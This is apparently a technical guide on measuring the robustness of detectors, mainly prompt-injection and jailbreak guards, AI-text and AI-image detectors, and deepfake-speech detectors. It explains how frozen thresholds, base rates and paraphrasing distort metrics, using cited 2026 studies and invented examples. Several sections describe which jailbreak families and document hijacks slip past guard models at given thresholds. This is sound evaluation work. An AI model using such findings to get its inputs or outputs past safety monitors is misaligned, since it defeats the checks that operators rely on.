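As an invented example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless inputs and 4 for attacks. An operator sets the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of harmless inputs exceed. Recall is then Φ(4 − 2.326) ≈ 95%. The difference between a random attack's score and a random harmless input's score has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √2, so AUROC is Φ(4/√2) ≈ 0.998.

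| Change to every score | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 95.3% | 1.0% |
| Falls by 2 | 0.998 | 37.2% | 0.0008% |
| Rises by 2 | 0.998 | 99.99% | 37.2% |

When every score falls by 2, the average attack scores 0.326 below the threshold and the detector misses most attacks. A rise of 2 instead puts the average harmless input 0.326 below the threshold, and the detector flags more than a third of harmless inputs.

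Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that applying any strictly increasing function g to the scores, not just adding a constant, leaves AUROC unchanged. Flagging inputs with g(s) ≥ τ is the same as applying some other threshold to the original score s. The old and new scores can therefore produce the same combinations of recall and false-positive rate, which make up the ROC curve, so the area under it stays the same. But the frozen threshold may now give the operator a different combination.

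### The equal error rate

Studies of fake speech usually report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-positive rate. In the example, both rates are 2.3% at a threshold of 2. After every score falls by 2, both are 2.3% at a threshold of 0, so the EER is unchanged. But an operator who left the threshold at 2 would now miss half the attacks.

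The EER is a detector's error rate after someone resets its threshold using the correct labels for the test data. Operators rarely have such labels for live traffic.

Zhou and Wang measured how much this matters for SSL-AASIST, a published detector trained on the ASVspoof 2019 collection. It gives genuine speech higher scores, so it rejects a recording as fake if the score is below the threshold. They set the threshold at 4.97, the equal-error point on ASVspoof 2019, and kept it there for two other collections:

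| Test data | EER | Genuine speech rejected at 4.97 | Fakes accepted at 4.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.21% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% |
| In-the-Wild | 11.18% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF | 7.92% | 33.9% | 0.2% |

The detector rejected nearly four in five genuine recordings at its frozen threshold. Its EER of 11.2%, however, suggests a detector that has got worse but might still be usable.

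The two error rates on In-the-Wild average 39.5%. Resetting the threshold with the correct labels would have cut that average to 11.2% or less, so at least 28 of the 39.5 points came from the threshold. Most of the rest came from worse ranking, since the detector's EER on ASVspoof 2019 was only 0.21%. Zhou and Wang tested only one detector, so the split could differ for others.

### Prompt-injection detectors under changed attacks

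In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied three released prompt-injection detectors and Qwen2.5-7B, a general chatbot model prompted to judge whether an input contained an injection. He set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on harmless prompts from a public collection, for an intended false-positive rate of 1%. He then kept the thresholds fixed and tested the detectors on other kinds of attack, including jailbreak prompts and "hijacks", which are instructions inside a document that change what a chatbot does with it.

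| Detector | Attacks | AUROC | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Direct injections | 0.942 | 53.2% | 1.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Jailbreak prompts | 0.993 | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Hijacks in documents | 0.625 | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Hijacks in documents | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Direct injections | 0.960 | 31.2% | 1.0% |
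| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | Hijacks in documents | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |

The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model ranked prompts more accurately on the jailbreak set than on the direct injections from the collection used to set its threshold. But it flagged 16.6% of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak set, many times the intended rate. This resembles the example in which every score rises.

For hijacks, the released detectors' main problem was ranking. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning a harmless document was more likely than not to score higher than one containing an attack, so moving the threshold couldn't have made it a useful detector.

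The judge's AUROC on hijacks was still fairly high, at 0.909, and Biswas attributes its missed attacks entirely to the threshold. The judge flagged only a tenth as many harmless documents as intended, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks. But we can't tell how many more from the AUROC alone. The AUROC would also be 0.909 if every attack scored above the same 90.9% of harmless documents and below the rest. In that case, the judge would catch no attacks at any false-positive rate below 9.1%.

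Biswas also reports that, on average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed a probability of at least 0.99 of being harmless. This high confidence mostly follows from the low thresholds. Prompt-Guard-2's threshold was 0.004, so any attack it missed must have been given a probability above 0.996 of being harmless.

### High AUROC with almost no recall

The problem with the judge's AUROC is general. If a detector has recall r at a false-positive rate α, its AUROC can be as high as (1 − α) + αr. With α = 1% and r = 0, that limit is 0.99, so a detector could have an AUROC of 0.99 and still catch no attacks at the operator's chosen false-positive rate.

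Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found real cases close to this extreme. They tested jailbreak detectors that use a chatbot's internal signals, covering four models and twelve families of jailbreak. One detector, MTK, scores a prompt by comparing the internal signals it produces with those produced by stored harmless and harmful examples.

They first set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, MTK then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the chatbot model. Setting a threshold with only 200 prompts should introduce some error, but chance alone would rarely push the false-positive rate above about 9%.

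The researchers then reset the thresholds using harmless ToxicChat prompts. MTK's false-positive rates on separate ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but recall also fell. For Llama-2, average recall across the twelve families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the earlier recall had depended on a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

Some families almost disappeared from view after the reset, despite high AUROC:

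| Jailbreak family | Chatbot model | AUROC | Recall after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a suffix to the request) | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN (evolves a template) | Mistral | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| SAA | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| AutoDAN | Llama-3 | 0.984 | 95.6% |

The researchers had just recalibrated the threshold, so these low recalls come from where the attacks' scores fall among the harmless prompts' scores, not from a frozen threshold. For SAA on Llama-2, recall rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. About 89% of these attacks must therefore have scored between the 92nd and 95th percentiles of the harmless prompts. Those scores are high enough to give an AUROC of 0.942 but slightly too low to pass the threshold at the 5.4% false-positive rate.

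An operator who could accept a 7.6% false positive rate would catch this family. At a 1% rate, no detector based on internal signals averaged more than 41.6% recall on any chatbot model, although the highest average AUROC was 0.962.

### Harmless text about security

AUROC also depends on which harmless inputs the researcher includes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three prompt-injection detectors and tested them first on held-out data from the same sources. The best, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an AUROC of 0.998 and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5.

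They then tested it on harmless prompts that discuss security, system prompts or instructions to a model. Shire and Kim took 872 of these from public collections, selecting them by topic without checking whether a detector would flag them. At the same threshold, the DeBERTa detector flagged 31.4% of the 872 on average across five training runs. It flagged 48.1% of another 600 that Shire and Kim had written to be difficult.

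The ordinary test set used to compute the AUROC of 0.998 didn't include these prompts. The AUROC accurately summarized the detector's performance on that set, but it didn't measure how the detector would rank attacks against harmless text on similar subjects.

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002. None of the three detectors had a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and flagged at most 10% of the security prompts from public collections. The lowest share of those prompts that the DeBERTa detector could flag while meeting the F1 requirement was 22.6% on average. In one of its training runs, 32.1% of all the security prompts scored at least 0.9 and 62.8% scored at most 0.1. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging the first group would also miss many attacks.

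The best threshold for F1 on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five training runs, but F1 barely changed, probably because few scores lay between the two extremes. An operator who saw only the thresholds might wrongly conclude that the detector's performance was unstable.

The security prompts are a stress test, not a sample of ordinary traffic. A recipe chatbot would receive few of them, while a chatbot for software developers might receive many.

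### When attacks are rare

AUROC and EER don't depend on how common attacks are, because researchers calculate both from rates within each class. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, does depend on it. If attacks make up a share π of traffic, recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Shire and Kim applied this to their DeBERTa detector. With one attack for every nine harmless prompts, its precision would be 0.893. With one attack for every 999 harmless prompts, which they consider realistic, its precision would be 0.070, or about 13 false alarms for every attack caught. The detector's scores, threshold and AUROC are the same in both cases. They calculated these precision figures from the test set's error rates and did not measure them on live traffic.

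The two precision figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.3%. If 5% of harmless traffic were security prompts with a false-positive rate of 31.4%, the overall false-positive rate would rise to about 2.8%. Precision at one attack in 1,000 would then halve to about 0.034.

The detector in the opening example would also have low precision when attacks are rare. With 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, its precision would be 8.7% if one input in 1,000 were an attack. Raising the threshold from 2.326 to 3.16 would increase precision to about 50% but reduce recall to 80%.

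Low precision matters much less if a flag only triggers a second check, as in the first stage of Anthropic's system. If each flag blocked a prompt, 13 wrongly blocked prompts for every attack caught might be too many.

### Perturbing one class or both

Researchers can also raise AUROC by changing only one of the two classes they compare. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tests nine AI-text detectors under several kinds of edit. The usual design edits the machine-written texts and compares them with untouched human ones. The paper adds a two-sided comparison, in which both classes receive the same edit:

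- one-sided AUROC = the chance that an edited machine text outscores a clean human text
- two-sided AUROC = the chance that an edited machine text outscores an edited human text

One detector, which uses the average log-likelihood of a text, had an AUROC of 0.752 on clean texts. After an edit that readers can't see, its one-sided AUROC rose to 0.996, which would suggest a nearly perfect detector. But its two-sided AUROC was 0.576, not much better than chance.

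The edit raised the scores of both classes. In the one-sided comparison, the detector could separate the classes by recognising which texts had been edited, regardless of who wrote them. It could no longer do this once both classes had the same edit.

The paper set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on half of the clean human texts and tested it on the other half. At that threshold, the log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 98% of the edited human texts as AI-written. When the researchers removed the edits before scoring, the rate returned to 1%.

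Grammar correction and formatting alter human writing too, so an operator can't assume that an edited text came from a machine. If only people hiding machine text made such edits, the one-sided figure would still be right, and the edit would help the detector, whose recall at the same threshold rose from 21% to 95%. Across both of the paper's collections, 31 of 162 combinations of detector and edit had a statistically significant gain in one-sided AUROC, but none had a significant gain in two-sided AUROC.

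AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions even when the human texts don't change. Paraphrasing machine texts raised the one-sided AUROC of Binoculars from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered its recall at the 1% threshold from 74% to 68%. The paper finds that paraphrasing made the scores of machine texts more uniform. This probably raised AUROC by lifting the lowest-scoring machine texts above most human texts, while leaving fewer above the 1% threshold. When human texts were paraphrased too, Binoculars flagged 14% of them.

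### Repairing an offset with one constant

If the scores have shifted but kept their order, an operator can restore good decisions by moving the threshold. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) do this for detectors of AI-generated images by adding a single constant to the logits, without changing the detector itself.

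Their argument starts from what a well-trained detector estimates. Its logit for an image x is approximately the log-odds that x is fake under the training data. If real images stay the same but the fakes and their share of traffic change, the correct logit becomes f(x) + Δ(x), where f(x) is the old logit and

Δ(x) = ln[P_new(x | fake) / P_train(x | fake)] + change in the log-odds of a fake.

If Δ(x) is the same for every image, adding it to each score or lowering the threshold by the same amount gives the best decisions on the new data.

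A change in the share of fake images shifts every image's log-odds of being fake by the same amount. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of real and fake images is used where only 1% are fake. The prior log-odds fall from 0 to ln(1/99) ≈ −4.6, so the probability threshold that minimises total errors rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

The ratio of the two densities is less likely to be constant, though Yang and colleagues assume it is roughly the same for all new fakes. Because each density must add up to 1, an exactly constant ratio would mean that the new fakes were a selection of the kinds seen in training, which seems unlikely for a new image generator. In practice, the repair works well without this assumption as long as most new fakes still score higher than most real images.

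Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on two benchmarks, using 100 images from the target data to choose the constant. When they had labels for those images, they estimated the distribution of logits in each class and chose the cut-off with the lowest total error. Average accuracy rose by between 1.6 and 16.2 percentage points, depending on the detector and benchmark. The table gives accuracy for some detectors on the GenImage benchmark, with the generator of the fake images in the second column:

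| Detector | Fake images from | Original threshold | Constant chosen with labels | Constant chosen without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | GLIDE | 53.2% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| UnivFD | BigGAN | 61.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| FreDect | VQDM | 49.9% | 49.4% | 34.9% |
| CNNSpot | BigGAN | 50.0% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

RINE's accuracy on images from GLIDE was 53.2% at its original threshold, barely better than guessing. Adjusting its scores by a single constant raised accuracy to 97.3%, so RINE must already have scored most GLIDE images higher than most real ones, and the original threshold was too high.

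CNNSpot's accuracy on BigGAN images stayed near 50% even with a constant chosen using labels. Calling every image real would also give 50% on a balanced set, so the order of CNNSpot's scores was almost useless for separating real images from generated ones with a threshold.

The constant also helped when images had been compressed. Moderate JPEG compression reduced CNNSpot's average accuracy on the other benchmark from 70.8% to 63.2%, and a constant chosen with labels raised it to 77.4%. Part of that gain came from correcting the original threshold, which was already badly placed for the uncompressed images. A constant chosen for the uncompressed images raised accuracy on them from 70.8% to 78.2%, so compression lowered CNNSpot's best achievable accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

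### When a constant can't help

Recalibration can undo an offset in the scores but not a change in how they rank the inputs. A researcher can distinguish the two by resetting the threshold on labelled target data. If this restores the original error rates, the problem was an offset. Any excess errors that remain need a fix other than recalibration.

The average score change in each class can also help show whether moving the threshold would be enough to fix the decisions. *Too Emotional to Be Fake?* (2026) compares speech in one emotion with speech whose emotion changes partway through an utterance. For each detector, it reports the mean score shift for fake and genuine speech, the difference between these shifts, the EER, and the changes in error rates at a threshold set on emotionally stable speech and then held fixed. Moving the threshold will probably be enough if both classes shift by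 the same amount and the EER stays the same, but probably not if the classes move closer together.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts containing security language to the DeBERTa detector's training data. This reduced the false alarm rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on the difficult prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. The added prompts resembled the difficult ones they had written, so the detector may have learned to recognise that style without learning much about harmless security text in general.

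Tehabsim and colleagues changed the order of MTK's scores by replacing 200 of its stored harmful examples with examples resembling SAA attacks. On Llama-3, recall for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA recall from 43.8% to 32.4% and average recall for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. The researchers recalibrated the threshold each time, so a badly placed threshold can't explain these losses.

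### What data a new threshold needs

An operator can set a threshold for a target false-positive rate using only harmless inputs from the new traffic. For a 1% target, the operator can take 1,000 of these inputs and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The true false-positive rate will be 1% on average, with a 95% upper bound of about 1.6%. With 100 inputs and the threshold at the highest score, the average is still 1%, but the upper bound is about 3%.

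The type of input matters as well as the number. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on small samples of ToxicChat still gave fewer false positives on real users' prompts than thresholds set on the same number of Dolly prompts. If the sample contains no attacks, though, the operator can't tell how much the new threshold has reduced recall.

Choosing a threshold that balances both kinds of error requires either examples of both classes or a method that needs no labels. Yang and colleagues' unlabelled method finds a point around which the logits balance. Without their further adjustment for uncertain scores, this point is the average logit.

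The average logit is a sensible threshold only if the classes are roughly balanced. Suppose real images have normally distributed logits with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, while fakes have a mean of 2. With equal numbers of each, the average is −1, which separates the two classes well. If only 5% of images are fake, the average is −3.7, and a threshold there would flag about 38% of real images.

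Zhou and Wang found a severe failure of this kind in speech. One of their methods treats the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as fake, then fits a new threshold between them. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of recordings are genuine, this cut the average of the two error rates from 39.5% to 24.4%. On the ASVspoof 2021 data, where only 3.8% are genuine, the detector accepted every fake. Even if every genuine recording had scored in the top quarter, about 85% of that quarter would still have been fakes.

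Matching the overall average and spread of the scores didn't work on In-the-Wild either, and raised the share of genuine recordings that the detector rejected from 78.7% to 89.9%. Only about 10% of the recordings used to set the original threshold were genuine, so the two datasets' averages would have differed even if neither class's scores had changed. An operator who uses an unlabelled method therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how common the target class is.

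A detector may also need different thresholds for different kinds of text. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) fixes one threshold for each AI-text detector using validation data, then tests the detectors on M4, a benchmark with five kinds of English text. A detector based on the language model RoBERTa had a balanced accuracy (the average of its recall on human and AI text) of 99.5% on questions and answers like those in its training data, but only 77.9% on M4.

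The detectors made different errors on different types of text. The RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged 51.6% of human-written Wikipedia texts but none of the human-written arXiv texts. A BERT-based detector wrongly flagged 41.5% of the human-written arXiv texts. On peer reviews, it flagged no human-written texts but missed half of the AI-written ones. Raising its threshold would protect more arXiv authors, but the detector would miss even more of the AI-written reviews.

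## What should a robustness study report?

A useful report lets readers work out what changed for the people who rely on the detector. This takes six steps, in order:

1. State the decision the detector serves, including what happens to a flagged input and which error costs more.
2. Fix the threshold on data that the study won't use again, and say how.
3. Score the same inputs with and without the change, for targets and harmless inputs alike.
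4. Measure the noise floor with a rerun or a placebo change.
5. Report drift, flips and error rates together, separately for each class.
6. Repeat the flip and error counts at any other threshold the operator might use.

The first step limits what a study can claim. Tehabsim and colleagues audited two jailbreak benchmarks by hand and found that the labels didn't reliably track actionable harm. They therefore interpret recall as the share of attack prompts detected, not as a measure of harmful outputs prevented.

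### Fixing the threshold

One option is to choose the largest acceptable false-positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged as AI-written, and then set each detector's threshold to stay within it. Jabarian and Imas (2025) did this in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, which compared four detectors on 1,992 human texts and matching sets of AI-written ones. They chose this method because a score of 0.9 can mean different things for different detectors, while a false-positive rate of 1% is comparable across them.

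A small change in the cap on false positives can make a detector useless. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI texts, depending on which model wrote them. With a cap of 0.5%, it missed all of them. Its false-positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold tested from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human texts apparently shared a top score with nearly all the AI texts, and no threshold can separate texts with the same score.

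Jabarian and Imas chose thresholds to meet the caps on the same texts they used to measure errors, so the detectors met most caps almost by construction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does the same for prompt-injection detectors and acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance. Jabarian and Imas's sample was also too small to check their strictest cap, 0.01%. One false positive among 1,992 texts is a rate of 0.05%, and by the rule of three, showing that the rate was below 0.01% would take about 30,000 human texts with no false positives.

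The caps also don't show what happens when human writing changes. Jabarian and Imas ran a rewriting tool on the AI texts but not on the human ones, so they could measure how many more AI texts the detectors missed, but not how many more human texts they wrongly flagged.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* set its thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate and checked them on held-out human texts, where the actual rates were 1.1% and 0.9% for its two collections. Its confidence intervals come from 1,000 resamples, each with a newly fitted threshold, so they include the uncertainty in the threshold.

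The data used to set the threshold should also resemble the inputs the detector will be used on. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight AI-text detectors so that each flagged at most 5% of the human texts in a development set. With the same thresholds, the detectors flagged between 3.87% and 30.20% of human texts on another benchmark.

Differences in text length alone can cause this. Suppose a detector averages per-token scores that vary independently. Cutting a text to a quarter of its length doubles the standard deviation of the average. A threshold set 2.33 standard deviations above the human mean, for a false-positive rate of 1%, is then 1.16 standard deviations above it, and the false-positive rate rises to 12.2%.

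*How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) gives this figure but finds that a real detector's false-positive rate can rise or fall on short texts, because the mean score can also shift with length. With thresholds set for 5% false positives on 200-token texts, Binoculars flagged 29% of human texts cut to 10 tokens, while a log-likelihood detector flagged 1%. A study should therefore report both the target false-positive rate and the actual rate on its unchanged inputs.

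The threshold must then stay the same in both conditions. *Attacking Only Half the Data* criticises an earlier benchmark, DetectRL, for refitting the threshold in every condition, which meant it couldn't show a rise in false positives. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes two designs. A single threshold set on validation data shows the performance an operator would get without labelled data from the new source. A separate threshold for each kind of text, as the RAID benchmark's leaderboard requires, shows what the detector could achieve after local recalibration.

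### Checking the pairs

Researchers should check a sample of changed inputs by hand, because a faulty change can make a detector look fragile. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a native speaker confirmed that the sampled texts with Singlish code-switching were authentic, but 20% to 30% had become refusals. The report should give the share of faulty pairs and, if possible, the results with and without them.

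Missing outputs can also distort the comparison. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether emotional appeals sway language models that make rule-bound decisions, such as approving a loan. The approval rate of Mistral-7B, one of the eight models tested, was 2.6 percentage points lower with emotional text than with neutral text. But the model also gave 63 fewer valid answers with neutral text, out of 1,080 expected in each condition. The missing answers could have biased the result by up to 5.8 points.

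Commercial detectors may change without notice. If researchers run the two conditions in mixed order, rather than one after the other, they are less likely to mistake an update for an effect of paraphrasing.

### A completed report

In this invented study, a guard model blocks any prompt it flags. The researchers set its threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on 5,000 harmless prompts. They then paraphrased 1,000 attacks and 1,000 other harmless prompts once each, and used a change in spacing as the placebo.

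| | Attack prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, before → after | 900 → 890 | 10 → 35 |
| Flags removed | 60 | 3 |
| Flags added | 50 | 28 |
| Net change in share flagged (95% interval) | −1.0 points (−3.1 to +1.1) | +2.5 points (+1.4 to +3.6) |
| Flip rate (95% interval) | 11.0% (9.2% to 13.1%) | 3.1% (2.2% to 4.4%) |
| Flip rate with placebo | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Logit drift: 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | −3.3, −0.1, +3.0 | −1.1, +1.0, +3.1 |
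| The same percentiles with placebo | −0.4, 0, +0.4 | −0.4, 0, +0.4 |
| Margin smaller than 1 logit, before → after | 14.3% → 15.2% | 3.2% → 8.5% |

With a flags added and r flags removed among n prompts, the interval for the net change is approximately

(a − r)/n ± 1.96 · √(a + r − (a − r)²/n) / n.

It assumes independent prompts, with one paraphrase each.

Across both classes, 141 of 2,000 decisions (7.05%) flipped. A study shouldn't present this figure as its main result, because live traffic would probably contain a much smaller share of attacks.

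The operator might later move the threshold, so the report repeats the main results one logit either side:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Attacks flipped | Harmless prompts flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit lower | 95.4% → 94.8% | 3.4% → 9.5% | 6.0% | 7.7% |
| As set | 90.0% → 89.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% | 11.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 logit higher | 81.1% → 79.6% | 0.2% → 1.0% | 17.1% | 1.0% |

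Raising the threshold reduces flips among harmless prompts but increases them among attacks, because the threshold moves closer to most of the attack scores. Reporting results at several thresholds also matters when a study compares detectors. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) finds that the models that ranked prompts best did not always perform best at strict thresholds.

The results support this conclusion:

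> At the chosen threshold, paraphrasing raised the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 3.5%. Recall could have fallen by as much as 3.1 points or risen by as much as 1.1. Paraphrasing flipped 11.0% of decisions on attacks and 3.1% on harmless prompts, while changing the spacing flipped 1.4% and 0.3%.

### How much change is too much?

The researchers in this example can't claim that recall stayed the same just because the change wasn't statistically significant. To make that claim, they would need to choose an equivalence margin, the largest change they would consider negligible, before seeing the results. The claim holds if the whole confidence interval for the change falls within that margin.

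Chun and Elkins compared decisions on cases with an emotional narrative and the same cases with neutral text of similar length, using a margin of ±3 percentage points. The approval rate changed by −0.1 points, and the interval, from −1.7 to +1.4, fell within the margin. Of 6,734 matched pairs, 194 (2.9%) flipped, 88 towards approval and 106 away from it.

They also reported the entropy of the answers, −Σ P·log₂P, where P is the share of answers giving each decision. It measures how mixed the answers are, and it differed by only 0.008 bits between conditions. Entropy can't replace the other two measures, because a model that goes from approving 90% of cases to approving 10% has an entropy of 0.47 bits both before and after.

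They base the 3-point margin on thresholds from the settings they studied: 4% to 5% for differences in lending approvals, about 5% for disagreement between raters in emergency triage, and 2% to 3% for grade rounding. They call the margin conservative, but it is no stricter than the grading figure. Disagreement between raters is also closer to a flip rate than to a net change, and the margin does not limit flips.

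A pilot with more persuasive narratives shows why a limit on flips might be useful. The net change was only +0.6 points, but 43.2% of pairs flipped. If approvals were about as common as in the main experiment (35%), random pairing would flip about 46% of pairs. The researchers may therefore have paired answers from different cases, or the decisions may have been extremely unstable. The interval for the net change, −3.6 to +4.8, extends beyond the margin, so the pilot doesn't establish equivalence.

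An average over several models can be within the margin even when one model isn't. In an extension to immigration cases, the average approval rate rose by 0.8 points (0.4 to 1.1), which is detectable but within the margin. The approval rate for Llama-3-8B rose by 6.1 points (3.2 to 8.7).

In the invented report, the 95% interval for recall extends slightly beyond a margin of ±3 points. The 90% interval that equivalence tests often use, −2.7 to +0.7, fits within that margin, so researchers should choose the confidence level in advance too.

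The same margin would be much too loose for false positives, because it would allow the rate to rise from 1% to nearly 4%. A service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day might accept 500 more wrongly blocked prompts, a margin of 0.5 percentage points. It could set a separate limit on the flip rate if inconsistent decisions would annoy users.

### Reading drift and flips together

The placebo provides a yardstick for drift. In this guide, drift is high if it is well above what the placebo causes, and flips are many if there are more than the operator can accept:

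| Drift | Flips | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | The change barely affects the detector, or the detector gives everything the same label | Recall, false-positive rate and a positive control |
| Low | Many | Many inputs start close to the threshold | Starting margins and the flip rate with the placebo |
| High | Few | Margins are wide, or scores move away from the threshold | Remaining margins and other thresholds the operator might use |
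| High | Many | Scores have shifted together, or the order of inputs has changed | Error rates after resetting the threshold on labelled, changed inputs |

The guide works best for one class at a time, and it needs upper quantiles of drift as well as the median. Grouping inputs by starting score, as Pinneri and Louizos did, helps show whether the flips come mainly from inputs near the threshold.

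Both classes in the invented report have high drift and many flips. Raising the threshold by one logit would bring the false-positive rate on paraphrased prompts back to 1.0%, but recall would be 79.6%, down from 90.0% at the same false-positive rate before paraphrasing. The same shift in both classes therefore can't explain the whole problem. The median score rose by 1 logit for harmless prompts and barely moved for attacks, so the two classes' scores are now closer together.

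### A detector that never flips

A detector that gives every input the same label would meet any equivalence margin. Researchers can check for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from recall, which gives zero for such a detector. In the invented report, the difference falls from 89.0 points to 85.5, so the guard still distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports both stability and accuracy for models that score a robot's progress on a task. It measures stability by counting how often paraphrasing the goal changes a verdict between failure and success, and accuracy by how far the average score is from a human rating. A model that gave every attempt the same score would be stable, but its scores would usually be far from the human ratings.

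A positive control tests whether the detector responds when it should. Chun and Elkins changed a fact that determined the correct decision, such as raising a loan applicant's credit score from 672 to 700 when the rule required 680. The models passed 82.2% of these tests, so they weren't simply repeating the same decision. The failures were concentrated in two academic scenarios. For a guard model, a researcher could replace the harmful request in a prompt with a harmless one and keep the surrounding text. If the guard still flags the prompt, it may be responding to that text.

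### Reporting with limited access

If only labels are available, the report can still include the paired table for each class, net changes, flip rates, the noise floor and the positive control. It can't include drift or margins, and it should say so.

Chun and Elkins had no confidence scores, so they compared the lengths of the models' answers, which averaged 164.2 tokens with emotional text and 161.1 with neutral text. The similar lengths don't show that the decisions were equally close to flipping with both kinds of text.

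Applying the change at several strengths gives a better idea of how close a decision is to flipping. If a detector samples its output, the share of repeated runs that flag a prompt can also serve as a rough score. A prompt flagged in 19 of 20 runs before a paraphrase and 12 of 20 afterwards is probably closer to a flip, even though the majority label is the same.

**Only rounded scores are available.** Rounding to two decimal places loses the most information near 0 and 1. A score of 1.00 could be any logit above 5.29, while a score of 0.98 covers logits from 3.66 to 4.18. If a score falls from 1.00 to 0.98, the logit has fallen by at least 1.11, with no upper limit. The report should give ranges for the quantiles of logit drift and leave out the mean. It should also say how many inputs had scores of 0.00 or 1.00.

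If the threshold is 0.98, rounding leaves the label uncertain for any input whose score is shown as 0.98. The report should count these inputs and use the detector's own labels for them if available.

Crowded scores can also make the threshold unstable. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested AI-text detectors on Kazakh, where the scores of machine-written passages and the highest-scoring human ones fell in the same narrow band just below 1. A threshold set for 1% false positives could land inside that band. Across three training runs of one detector, recall ranged from 32.4% to 99.7%. A study of such a detector should report each training run separately.

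**The threshold is unknown.** Jabarian and Imas found that the commercial detectors' interfaces didn't disclose the vendors' thresholds. If a detector returns both a score and a label, a researcher can narrow the range of possible thresholds. For example, if the highest unflagged score is 0.62 and the lowest flagged score is 0.65, a single fixed threshold must be above 0.62 and no higher than 0.65. Rescoring a small set of reference inputs at the end of the study would show whether the vendor had moved the threshold. If the detector returns only scores, the researcher can set a threshold on separate harmless data and plot the flip rate across all plausible thresholds.

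A published threshold is useful only if it applies to the exact detector being tested. Binoculars has one for a particular pair of language models, and *CrisisFake* did not apply it to other pairs. The study also didn't invent a default for its version of Fast-DetectGPT, which had no legitimate one. It derived new thresholds from a separate set of 6,000 texts, which helped it distinguish a badly placed threshold from poor ranking.

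In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim kept the built-in thresholds of outside detectors but tuned their own detectors' thresholds on validation data. They compared recall, F1 and false-positive rates only within each group, because a difference between groups could come from the thresholds rather than the detectors' ability. Differences between flip rates measured at undisclosed thresholds could also come from the thresholds.
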